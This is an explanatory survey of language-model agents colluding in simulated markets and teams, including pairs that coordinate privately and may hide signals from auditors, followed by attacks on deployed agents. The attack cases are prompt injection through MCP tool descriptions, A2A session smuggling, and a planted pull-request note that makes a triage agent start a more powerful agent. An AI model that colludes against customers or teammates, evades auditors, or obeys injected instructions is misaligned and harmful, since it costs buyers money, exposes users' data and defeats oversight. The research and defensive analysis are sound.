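Suppose two sellers offer similar products to 10,000 possible customers, and each unit costs the seller €1. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use a standard demand formula for such markets. With their values, the first seller's sales in one period are

q₁ = 10,000 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

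where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller.

| Prices | First seller's sales | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47 | 4,717 | €2,217 | €2,217 |
| Both charge €1.92 | 3,668 | €3,375 | €3,375 |
| First charges €1.66, second €1.92 | 6,211 | €4,099 | €2,020 |

The competitive price is €1.47, because when both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price. The joint-profit price, which a single owner of both businesses would choose, is about €1.92. This higher price is unstable if the sellers compete only once, since either can earn €724 more by cutting its own price to €1.66.

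If the sellers compete every day, the second seller sees the price cut and can charge €1.47 the next day. The first seller's best reply is also €1.47, which earns it €1,158 less that day than the joint-profit price would. This loss exceeds the €724 it gained from the cut, even if both sellers return to €1.92 afterwards. The threat is credible because once both expect €1.47, neither can earn more by charging a different price.

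The sellers must care enough about the future. Let δ be the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. If undercutting leads to competitive prices forever, it doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ (4,099 − 3,375) / (4,099 − 2,217) = 0.38

If the punishment lasts only one period, δ must be at least 724/1,158, or 0.63. If the second seller took three days to notice the cut, the first would gain €2,172, and one day of punishment would no longer be enough.

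Each seller needs to see only the other's price. Similar threats can also support many lower prices, so the example doesn't explain how the sellers arrive at €1.92. Sellers who can talk can name a price, while silent ones have to find it by trial and error.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could find such a scheme by themselves. Each seller used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a after the sellers charged the pair of prices s in the previous period. After each period the program updates one entry:

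new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q after the new prices)

The constant α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of previous prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. They started with no knowledge of demand and could not exchange messages.

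The study measures success by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a seller's average profit after learning, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the profit at the joint-profit price. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how the programs learned and experimented. In the example above, a gain of 85 per cent means a profit of about €3,200 a day.

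High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding to the 15 permitted prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anyone, also made only small gains. With normal memory and patience, at one representative setting, each program's prices were an exact best reply to the other's in about half the sessions. On average, programs at that setting fell 0.2 per cent short of the best they could have done.

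Calvano and colleagues also forced a trained program to cut its price, and its rival responded by cutting its own. They describe a limited period of punishment followed by a gradual return to the earlier prices. This is the best evidence that the programs had learned a strategy like the one in the example, and they had learned it from prices alone.

The main practical objection is that the pricing algorithms learned slowly. At a mid-range setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the question of time scale open. Critics also object that two identical sellers facing steady demand are a poor model of a real market. In further tests, collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial, and it persisted when sellers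 differed or demand changed randomly. The simulated market still leaves out much that real sellers deal with, such as contracts and stock shortages.

### Language-model sellers

Language models already have general knowledge, so they don't need years of practice in one market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the same market for 300 periods. Each seller received prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being a program.

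Prices rose above the competitive level under two versions of the instructions, but by different amounts. Sellers whose instructions repeated that they should not undermine profitability earned close to the joint-profit maximum. In the other version, sellers were told that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and they charged an average of 1.69, in the units of the example above. Telling these sellers to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and the average price was 1.79.

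These results answer the objection about slow learning, but the evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. Under the first version, a seller's price fell by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its competitor's price had fallen in the previous period. If a competitor cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the seller would therefore lower its own by less than 0.03 in the next period, too little to make the competitor's cut unprofitable. The real response to such a large cut may be stronger, since the estimate is an average over ordinary price movements. But when Fish and colleagues paired a seller from each version, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more, so the high-priced seller did not deter it from undercutting.

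The prospect of a price war may do more than actual retaliation to keep prices high. The researchers rewound finished runs, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the seller set its price again. The price rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The replacement also erased some of the seller's other notes, but the opposite effects suggest that the content of the sentences mattered.

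Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition, in which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of rewards and punishments. Customers pay too much in either case, but a program that keeps prices high out of caution is easier for a new competitor to undercut.

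*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that language-model sellers drifted into high prices without a communication channel, and that instructions to behave fairly often did not prevent it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The stations must report price changes to a public database, so rivals can see each other's prices almost immediately.

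The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals, because they had no list of adopters. Among stations that adopted the software, margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Better demand forecasts would not easily explain it, because they should also have helped stations without rivals. Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those expecting higher margins might be more likely to do so. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions across each brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions. The data can't show what the programs had learned, whether they punished price cuts, or whether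 any managers had talked to each other.

### What talking adds

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had groups of people play sellers, with and without a chance to talk. Talking raised profits in groups of every size tested. The gain was largest in medium-sized groups, because two sellers can often keep prices high without talking, while large groups find it difficult even when they can talk.

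Groups that had talked also kept colluding after the researchers closed the channel. They had already settled on a price and could keep to it by watching each other. Closing a channel after agents have used it may not stop the collusion, particularly if the agents keep notes between sessions.

Fewer experiments have compared language-model sellers with and without a channel. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that direct messages between sellers made collusion more likely. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models used channels to collude, and suggest that collusion could be worse in real markets with such channels than in their own simulated market, which had none. But in Buscemi and colleagues' four games, more communication did not always increase cooperation. Sellers' promises also aren't binding,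 so a seller that says it will charge €1.92 still gains by undercutting its rival unless the rival can see the price and respond.

### A private channel inside a team

Agents on a team can also collude, serving a few members at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private channel leads to this. It used Terrarium, the test bed with shared boards, and three tasks: scheduling meetings, moving patients through hospitals and dividing up software work.

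In the software task, each agent chooses one job or none. Each job has a cost that depends on the agent's skills and available hours, and only that agent knows its own costs. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs taken, and falls with the agents' costs and whenever two agents take the same job. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds and then choose.

Because the score is a formula, the researchers can calculate what each agent gave up. An agent's regret is

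regret = (best reward it could have received, given the others' choices) − (reward it received)

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair suspected of colluding. If the two members of the pair could have gained another 1 and 3 points, and the four other agents another 5 points each, the average regrets are 2 for the pair and 5 for the others, so the coalition advantage is 3. Overall regret measures how far the team's total score fell below the best possible.

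Regret depends only on actions, so the researchers separately had GPT-5.4 rate the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed with human readers' ratings about as well as one human reader's ratings agreed with the others'.

In the main experiment, all the agents could use a public channel. The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without hinting that they should collude. For each of 19 models, they compared the results with and without the private channel, using the same ten random starting points.

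| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of collusion in messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The private channel clearly changed what agents wrote but did not reliably increase their gains. Eleven of the 19 models had a higher coalition advantage with the channel, and about half would be expected to by chance alone. This test does not support the claim in the paper's summary that most of the models have a propensity to collude.

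Even the change in messages may be partly innocent. In one example from the paper, an agent privately claims a job and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. The rating scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a half-point increase doesn't necessarily indicate collusion. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a private channel lets the pair exchange more messages, and they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

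In a longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 starting points, coalition advantage did increase, by 2.18 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they chose the model for its high first result.

Nakamura and colleagues also told the pair explicitly to maximise its own joint reward. The collusion rating then rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19 models, and the coalition advantage was above its original level for 15. However, written plans did not reliably predict actions. Models with larger increases in the rating did not tend to have larger increases in coalition advantage. Some pairs planned to favour themselves and then chose jobs that did not, which they call "collusion on paper". A pair running on the model Kimi K2 still missed better jobs when its members chose first, so competition for the jobs was not the only obstacle.

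An auditor who reads only messages would therefore accuse some agents that did no harm, while one who looks only at results may miss a plan that failed this time but could work later. Comparing messages with results is easier in the experiments than in practice, because the researchers know which two agents to suspect and can calculate the best possible choice. A real team's work seldom has an exact score, and its effects may appear much later.

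### Prohibitions and penalties

Developers can tell agents not to collude, but sellers told to maximise profit still have a reason to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that enforced rules work better than prompts. The study follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two language-model firms without a communication channel divided two products between them.

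The firms choose quantities, and the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity sold. Each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Even competing firms would make more of their cheaper product, so the researchers measured how far the firms specialised beyond that and how strongly one firm dominated each product. They combined these measures into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

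They ran 90 trials under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. In the first condition, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited it. In the third, a separate program monitored the quantities and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, then short suspensions. Firms could earn back their good standing.

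| Condition | Average score | Trials with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The prohibition made no reliable difference, and under it the average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement reduced the score for every pair of models. The program took action in 81 of the 90 trials and imposed 427 fines, so the firms did not simply obey from the start.

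The reasoning behind the penalties is the same as for punishment by a rival. If p is the probability of detection, S the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, then collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ

In the earlier pricing example, Δπ is €1,158 a day. To deter collusion, a regulator that detects it half the time would need a penalty of at least €2,316 per day of collusion.

The drop from 50 to 5.6 per cent may overstate the benefit to customers. The program penalised firms using measures of concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored the trials with the same kind of measures. Firms that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would therefore score well even if they limited competition in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raise this risk themselves.

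Dividing a market also doesn't necessarily raise prices. With the costs above, competing firms would produce about 47 and 27 units of each product, at a price of 63.3. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near 80 and 5 units, which lowers the price to 57.5 and leaves profit almost unchanged. Customers are worse off only if a firm later uses its dominance to cut production. The experiment is good evidence that penalties change behaviour when prohibitions don't, but a stronger test would measure what customers pay.

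### Evidence for auditors and courts

The enforcement program needed no messages, because its rules applied to quantities it could observe. Competition law usually depends on an agreement or something close to one, which is harder to prove. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agreement raised prices or that the sellers carried it out. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies don't reach a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

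Neither law prohibits a seller from watching a rival's public prices and responding to them. Parallel prices can support a case, but courts normally want further evidence, such as contact between the sellers or conduct that makes sense only if they had an agreement. The seller programs that Calvano and colleagues trained would leave very little of this evidence. In a column quoted by Boing Boing, the researchers warned that such programs "leave no trace of concerted action".

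A channel can therefore make collusion easier to organise and easier to prove. If two competing companies' agents wrote that they would both charge €1.92, the logs could be evidence of an agreement even if one agent then undercut the other. Courts haven't settled whether programs can make such an agreement without any person knowing, so companies can't count on ignorance as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

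Language-model sellers leave some written evidence even without a channel. The notes in Fish and colleagues' main experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned price wars, mostly as something to avoid. Such notes may reveal why a seller kept its price high, but one seller's private reasoning doesn't show that it agreed on anything with another. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what drove its choice, so the researchers replaced the notes to test their effect. A merchant who asks the model about collusion may get false reassurance, since GPT-4 replied that it would not help sellers collude.

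Inside a single company, competition law generally doesn't apply, and the record matters mainly to the company's own auditors. Nakamura and colleagues tested this kind of auditing with pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents told to favour themselves. Another copy of the model read the private channel and posted a report on the public board whenever it found coordination. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs, but the size of the reduction is uncertain (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.1). Auditors can't rely on reading alone, because agents may hide signals in messages that look ordinary.

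Whether agents should have a messaging channel depends on whether they are supposed to work together. Competing sellers seldom need one to set their prices, so closing it does little harm, although it does not prevent tacit collusion. A team needs to communicate, but it can usually do so where an auditor can read every message. The agents in *COLOSSEUM* already had a public channel, so they could still have communicated without the private one.

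A regulator could instead counter tacit collusion by limiting what sellers observe, for example by delaying the publication of prices. In the two-seller example, a three-day delay tripled the gain from undercutting. But customers use the same public prices to find the cheaper seller, so if the delay hides a price cut from them too, the seller has less reason to make it.

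## Incidents and defences in deployed systems

Reports from products in use can show how an attacker might exploit a real weakness and what the owner did about it, but not how often attackers succeed, because researchers choose where to look and victims may stay silent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid researchers for reporting flaws in their agents but did not publish advisories, so even known weaknesses can be missing from the public record. A single case also has no control group, so it seldom shows whether the same attacker would have got in some other way if the agents had exchanged no messages.

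The security company Check Point has published one of the few available rates. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports the company's finding that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed. A detection may be a failed attempt, a researcher's test or a false alarm, so this figure is not the attack rate in the break-even formula. It is also a rate per prompt, and an agent processes many prompts in one task. If 1 per cent of prompts carried an attack and a task took 20 prompts, about 18 per cent of tasks would contain at least one attack (1 − 0.99²⁰), or fewer if attacks came in clusters.

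### What MCP and A2A carry

Most deployed agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created in late 2024 and has since donated to a Linux Foundation body. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Google have also adopted it. The application that runs the agent connects to an MCP server, a program that provides access to a tool or data source. The server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format, and the application shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server a request and passes the result back to the model.

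A tool server's owner can insert text into the model's input through both tool descriptions and tool results. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a rogue server offered a random fact of the day, then changed its tool description to include instructions for the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker, using a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved.

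MCP's July 2026 revision requires the login standard OAuth 2.1, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). The client receives a token, a string that the server accepts as proof that the user has granted certain access. The token doesn't prove that a tool description is honest or that the user wanted a particular request. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision leaves more of the enforcement to developers. For example, the client now holds information about the state of the work, which an attacker may be able to alter unless the server checks it.

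Developers can also get the login wrong. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports five flaws in the official TypeScript library for MCP. One made servers accept tokens issued for a different service, and another delivered one client's replies to someone else. For three of the five, operators had to change their own code in addition to installing the update. A flaw in the Python library let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026).

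Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card listing its address, skills and accepted login methods. Another agent reads the card and sends a task as text, files or structured data, and the two may exchange further messages before the result comes back. Ordinary web encryption and credentials establish who is connected. Each application must decide for itself whether the caller may request the task and whether to trust what it receives.

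Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how an agent can abuse its conversation with another agent. A financial assistant asked a remote research agent for market news, and the research agent, which Unit 42 had made malicious, asked follow-up questions before answering. In one demonstration the assistant revealed its instructions and conversation history, and in another it bought shares that the user had not ordered. The user saw only the final answer. Unit 42 called the attack session smuggling and recommended that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the remote agent can't influence. The attack exploited the trust between connected agents, not a flaw in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, and Unit 42 reported no real victims.

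### A comment that starts another agent

The public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, had a weakness of this kind even though its agents used no agent-to-agent protocol. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two agents in the repository. A triage agent read pull requests, which are changes that anyone may propose, and could comment on and label them. A more powerful agent started only when a trusted account posted a comment beginning with a particular command.

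The triage agent posted from a user account with collaborator status, so its comments passed that check. An earlier, more obvious injection had failed because the triage agent followed the project's contribution guidelines, so Lisichkin presented the new instruction as one of those guidelines. Lisichkin wrote a pull request whose description included a note telling triage that this part of the code had to go through an automated reviewer, which triage started by posting a certain line. The triage agent posted the line, and the second agent started work on instructions that Lisichkin had written.

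The second agent could run any shell command because its settings left out the list of permitted tools. An attacker could have used its access token to edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and post approvals. This access was enough to fake the record of a code review, but not to merge the code.

Google's developers soon added an agent that wrote bug fixes, and Lisichkin found that a public-facing agent could start this one too. A filter allowed it to run only two programs, but one of them, git, can launch others. The machine it ran on also held a long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account.

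Google hardened the repository and confirmed in July 2026 that it had fixed the later weakness. It paid no reward for the first report because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. Lisichkin reports no harm and ran the first attack in a copy of the set-up. However, another researcher had already injected text into the output of the real triage agent.

Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, calls this attack the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. That is generous, since the attack was only demonstrated. Runloop (2026) also describes earlier weaknesses between agents at ServiceNow, which the company fixed before any customer was known to have been harmed.

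The two agents interacted through a comment thread, which is a shared workspace. The check covered only the account that posted the comment, not the source of its text, so a digital signature would have made no difference. The triage agent could not have posted the command if it had been limited to choosing from a fixed set of labels.

### Servers that fetch any address

Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all had the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, attributes all five reports to the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Each server sent requests to addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led. An attacker who could steer the agent could make the server contact machines inside the organisation's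 network, which outsiders normally can't reach.

The trusted link here runs from an agent to a tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, the official US record of the Google flaw, explains that the server cleaned up its input but followed redirects without checking their destination. An attacker could therefore supply a harmless-looking path that redirected elsewhere. Google's fix compares destinations with lists of allowed and blocked addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching pages, and only one of them checked the address against an approved list.

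All five organisations have fixed their servers, and Stanciuc describes no break-ins through them. Mohiuddin says that five servers run by the US federal government still have open findings. He predicted in May that teams with no code in common would repeat this mistake, and the five reports support his prediction. They don't show how common the mistake is, because he was searching for it. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports a larger count, spread over 118 MCP servers, but it also covers weaknesses, not attacks.

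According to *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), Mohiuddin also describes longer attacks, which he calls protocol pivoting. A false instruction enters one agent, which passes it to the next as an ordinary request from a trusted agent, until it reaches an MCP server that holds credentials. Antipov advises treating other agents' messages as untrusted input and authorising each sensitive action separately. Closing the channel between the agents would shorten the chain, but an attacker could still reach the server through any single agent that reads outside text and can call the server itself.

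### Stolen sessions at Mittwald

In October 2026, an attacker gained access to customers' session tokens at Mittwald, a German web hosting company. Customers could connect their AI assistants to Mittwald's control panel through an MCP server, which handled the tokens that prove a user has already logged in. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's own reports. The attacker first probed the server on 21 October. On 27 October he registered a new account, exploited a flaw five minutes later and read other customers' tokens. He didn't need their passwords or second factors, because the service had already checked these before issuing the tokens.

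Mittwald noticed the attack on 4 November, switched the server off, revoked all the tokens and later counted 56 compromised customer projects. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that a second attack followed in the night before 12 November, after which the company again closed its control panel and remote access. Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the speed of the attack, which an ordinary script could also explain. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the flaw lay in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

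The connector let an outsider collect credentials and gain an insider's access without having to deceive any agent with a false message. The case also comes close to having a comparison group, which case reports usually lack. Mittwald says that the attack affected only customers who had used the MCP server, so customers of the same host who had never connected an assistant kept their tokens.

Agents that act on observed behaviour can also be attacked. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which started certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had made it. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's email. The attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser, whereas anyone could open a pull request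 in Google's repository.

### A thousand agents and one database

Companies have kept enlarging their agent teams despite such findings. Since February 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has let a lead agent delegate work to several teammates, which also coordinate with each other (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin, November 2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 agents.

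Dozens of agents and one researcher had already written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic in September, using 11 days and about 6 billion tokens of output. The 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, or roughly 2 million per agent, and without a researcher directing them. But Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so the shorter time can't be credited to the team's organisation alone.

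One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Each ran in an isolated sandbox with no internet access, connected only to a gateway that passed requests to the language model, a code repository and a shared database. The agents could not message each other directly, so they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work by writing entries in the database.

In early attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a platform that showed which statements were still unproved and ready to work on. For the larger team, it chose an ordinary database, partly because a database can handle many agents writing at once.

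Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and had to request a merge into the main branch, where a grader checked the proof. A classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents wrote their notes to the database through shell commands, so the classifier could examine those too.

The proof checker gives this team a protection that few others have, because a helper that falsely reports a finished proof can't get it past the checker, whatever credentials it holds. But a false note that some approach is hopeless would never go through the checker, and it could send hundreds of agents in the wrong direction.

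Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Having a lead agent assign defined tasks is closer to the tool-like arrangement, but it also makes the lead a valuable target for attackers.

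### Certificates for cars

Vehicle engineers designed defences against insiders before many cars had radios. In the reference design for the US credential system, a car has 20 valid pseudonym certificates each week. To expel the car, an authority has to cancel all of its certificates, including those for future weeks, without listing each one.

It can do this because each certificate contains a value derived from a secret seed, and the seed for each week is a hash of the previous week's:

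s(week + 1) = H(s(week))

A hash function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The authority publishes the car's current seed on a revocation list. Receivers can then calculate the values for this week and every later week, and reject matching certificates, but they can't work backwards to recognise the car's earlier messages. In the full design, two separate bodies each supply half of the secret, so neither can track a car alone.

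Europe uses a simpler method for its short-lived certificates. The authority refuses to issue new certificates to an expelled car, and cars don't download a list of revoked ones. European policy lets a car hold up to 100 certificates for the same period, each valid for at most a week, and load them up to three months in advance. An expelled car could therefore send valid messages for up to three months. China has its own certificate system, based on its national encryption algorithms.

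Certificates also limit what a sender may claim. An ordinary car's certificate does not authorize it to announce itself as an ambulance, so an insider needs a valid certificate that covers the claim.

An authority can act on a false message only after somebody notices it. In 2023 ETSI, the European standards body, published a format for cars to report suspicious messages with supporting evidence. The authority must then judge these reports, since an insider can also file false ones to get an honest car expelled. This was still the least developed part of the system in the mid-2020s, consisting mainly of standards and trials.

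Deployment has been slow. US regulators proposed requiring radios in new cars in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2024 they adopted final rules for radios based on mobile-phone technology, and the Department of Transportation set a goal of equipping 20 per cent of the national highway system by 2028. Volkswagen has built radios into the Golf in Europe since late 2019, but EU governments rejected common rules for such systems that year. China has concentrated on roadside equipment. In 2024 it chose 20 cities and city groups for large pilots, and its industry ministry counted more than 8,700 roadside units. With so few radios in use, attackers have had little reason to forge messages, so the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that the defences work.

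### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxi companies have built their vehicles to drive without radio messages from other vehicles or traffic lights. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and it uses them to read traffic lights and predict other cars' movements. Waymo's cars coordinate with other traffic by observation because most of that traffic has no radio for exchanging messages.

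Driverless cars still message remote staff for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars could treat junctions with failed lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests for staff to confirm what to do, even though they had the sensors to proceed. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting in the road for answers added to the congestion. The effect resembled jamming, although no attacker was involved.

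### Removing an insider

Vehicle systems have a common authority that can expel a car of any make, whereas most agent credentials belong to a single service. This can be an advantage. Mittwald issued its own tokens and could revoke them all without anyone else's approval, while a European car may keep its certificates for months.

Public MCP servers show the weakness of having no single service in charge. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 of these servers, some of which were listed at expired domains. An attacker might register such a domain and take over the server's identity. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers because those servers appear in their training data. Nobody can withdraw the servers from every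 agent that might install them, whereas a revocation list can withdraw a car.

Revocation also suits cars better than AI agents because, with cars, the problem is usually the sender itself. Expelling a car whose radio has been tampered with ends the attack. But when injected text on a web page misleads an agent, a replacement running the same model will probably read the same page and make the same mistake, so the operator has to remove the text or reduce what the agent may do. The ADK agents needed narrower permissions more than new credentials.

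Agent operators can watch their own teams far more closely than any road authority can watch traffic. Anthropic, for example, sent every request from 1,000 agents through one gateway. The designers of vehicle credentials made a car's messages hard to link to each other to protect drivers, but this also makes it harder to trace a car that sends false messages. Agent operators lose their advantage when agents from different companies interact, because each operator sees only its own side of the exchange.

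Cars can check the content of messages better than agents can, because they can compare it with radar readings and the limits of physics. An agent can test a teammate's code, but has no comparable way to check a sentence such as "the manager has approved this". Google and Anthropic therefore put a separate check before the final action, either a maintainer who merges the code or a program that verifies the proof. Mittwald had no such check between a stolen token and a customer's website, and took eight days to notice the thief.
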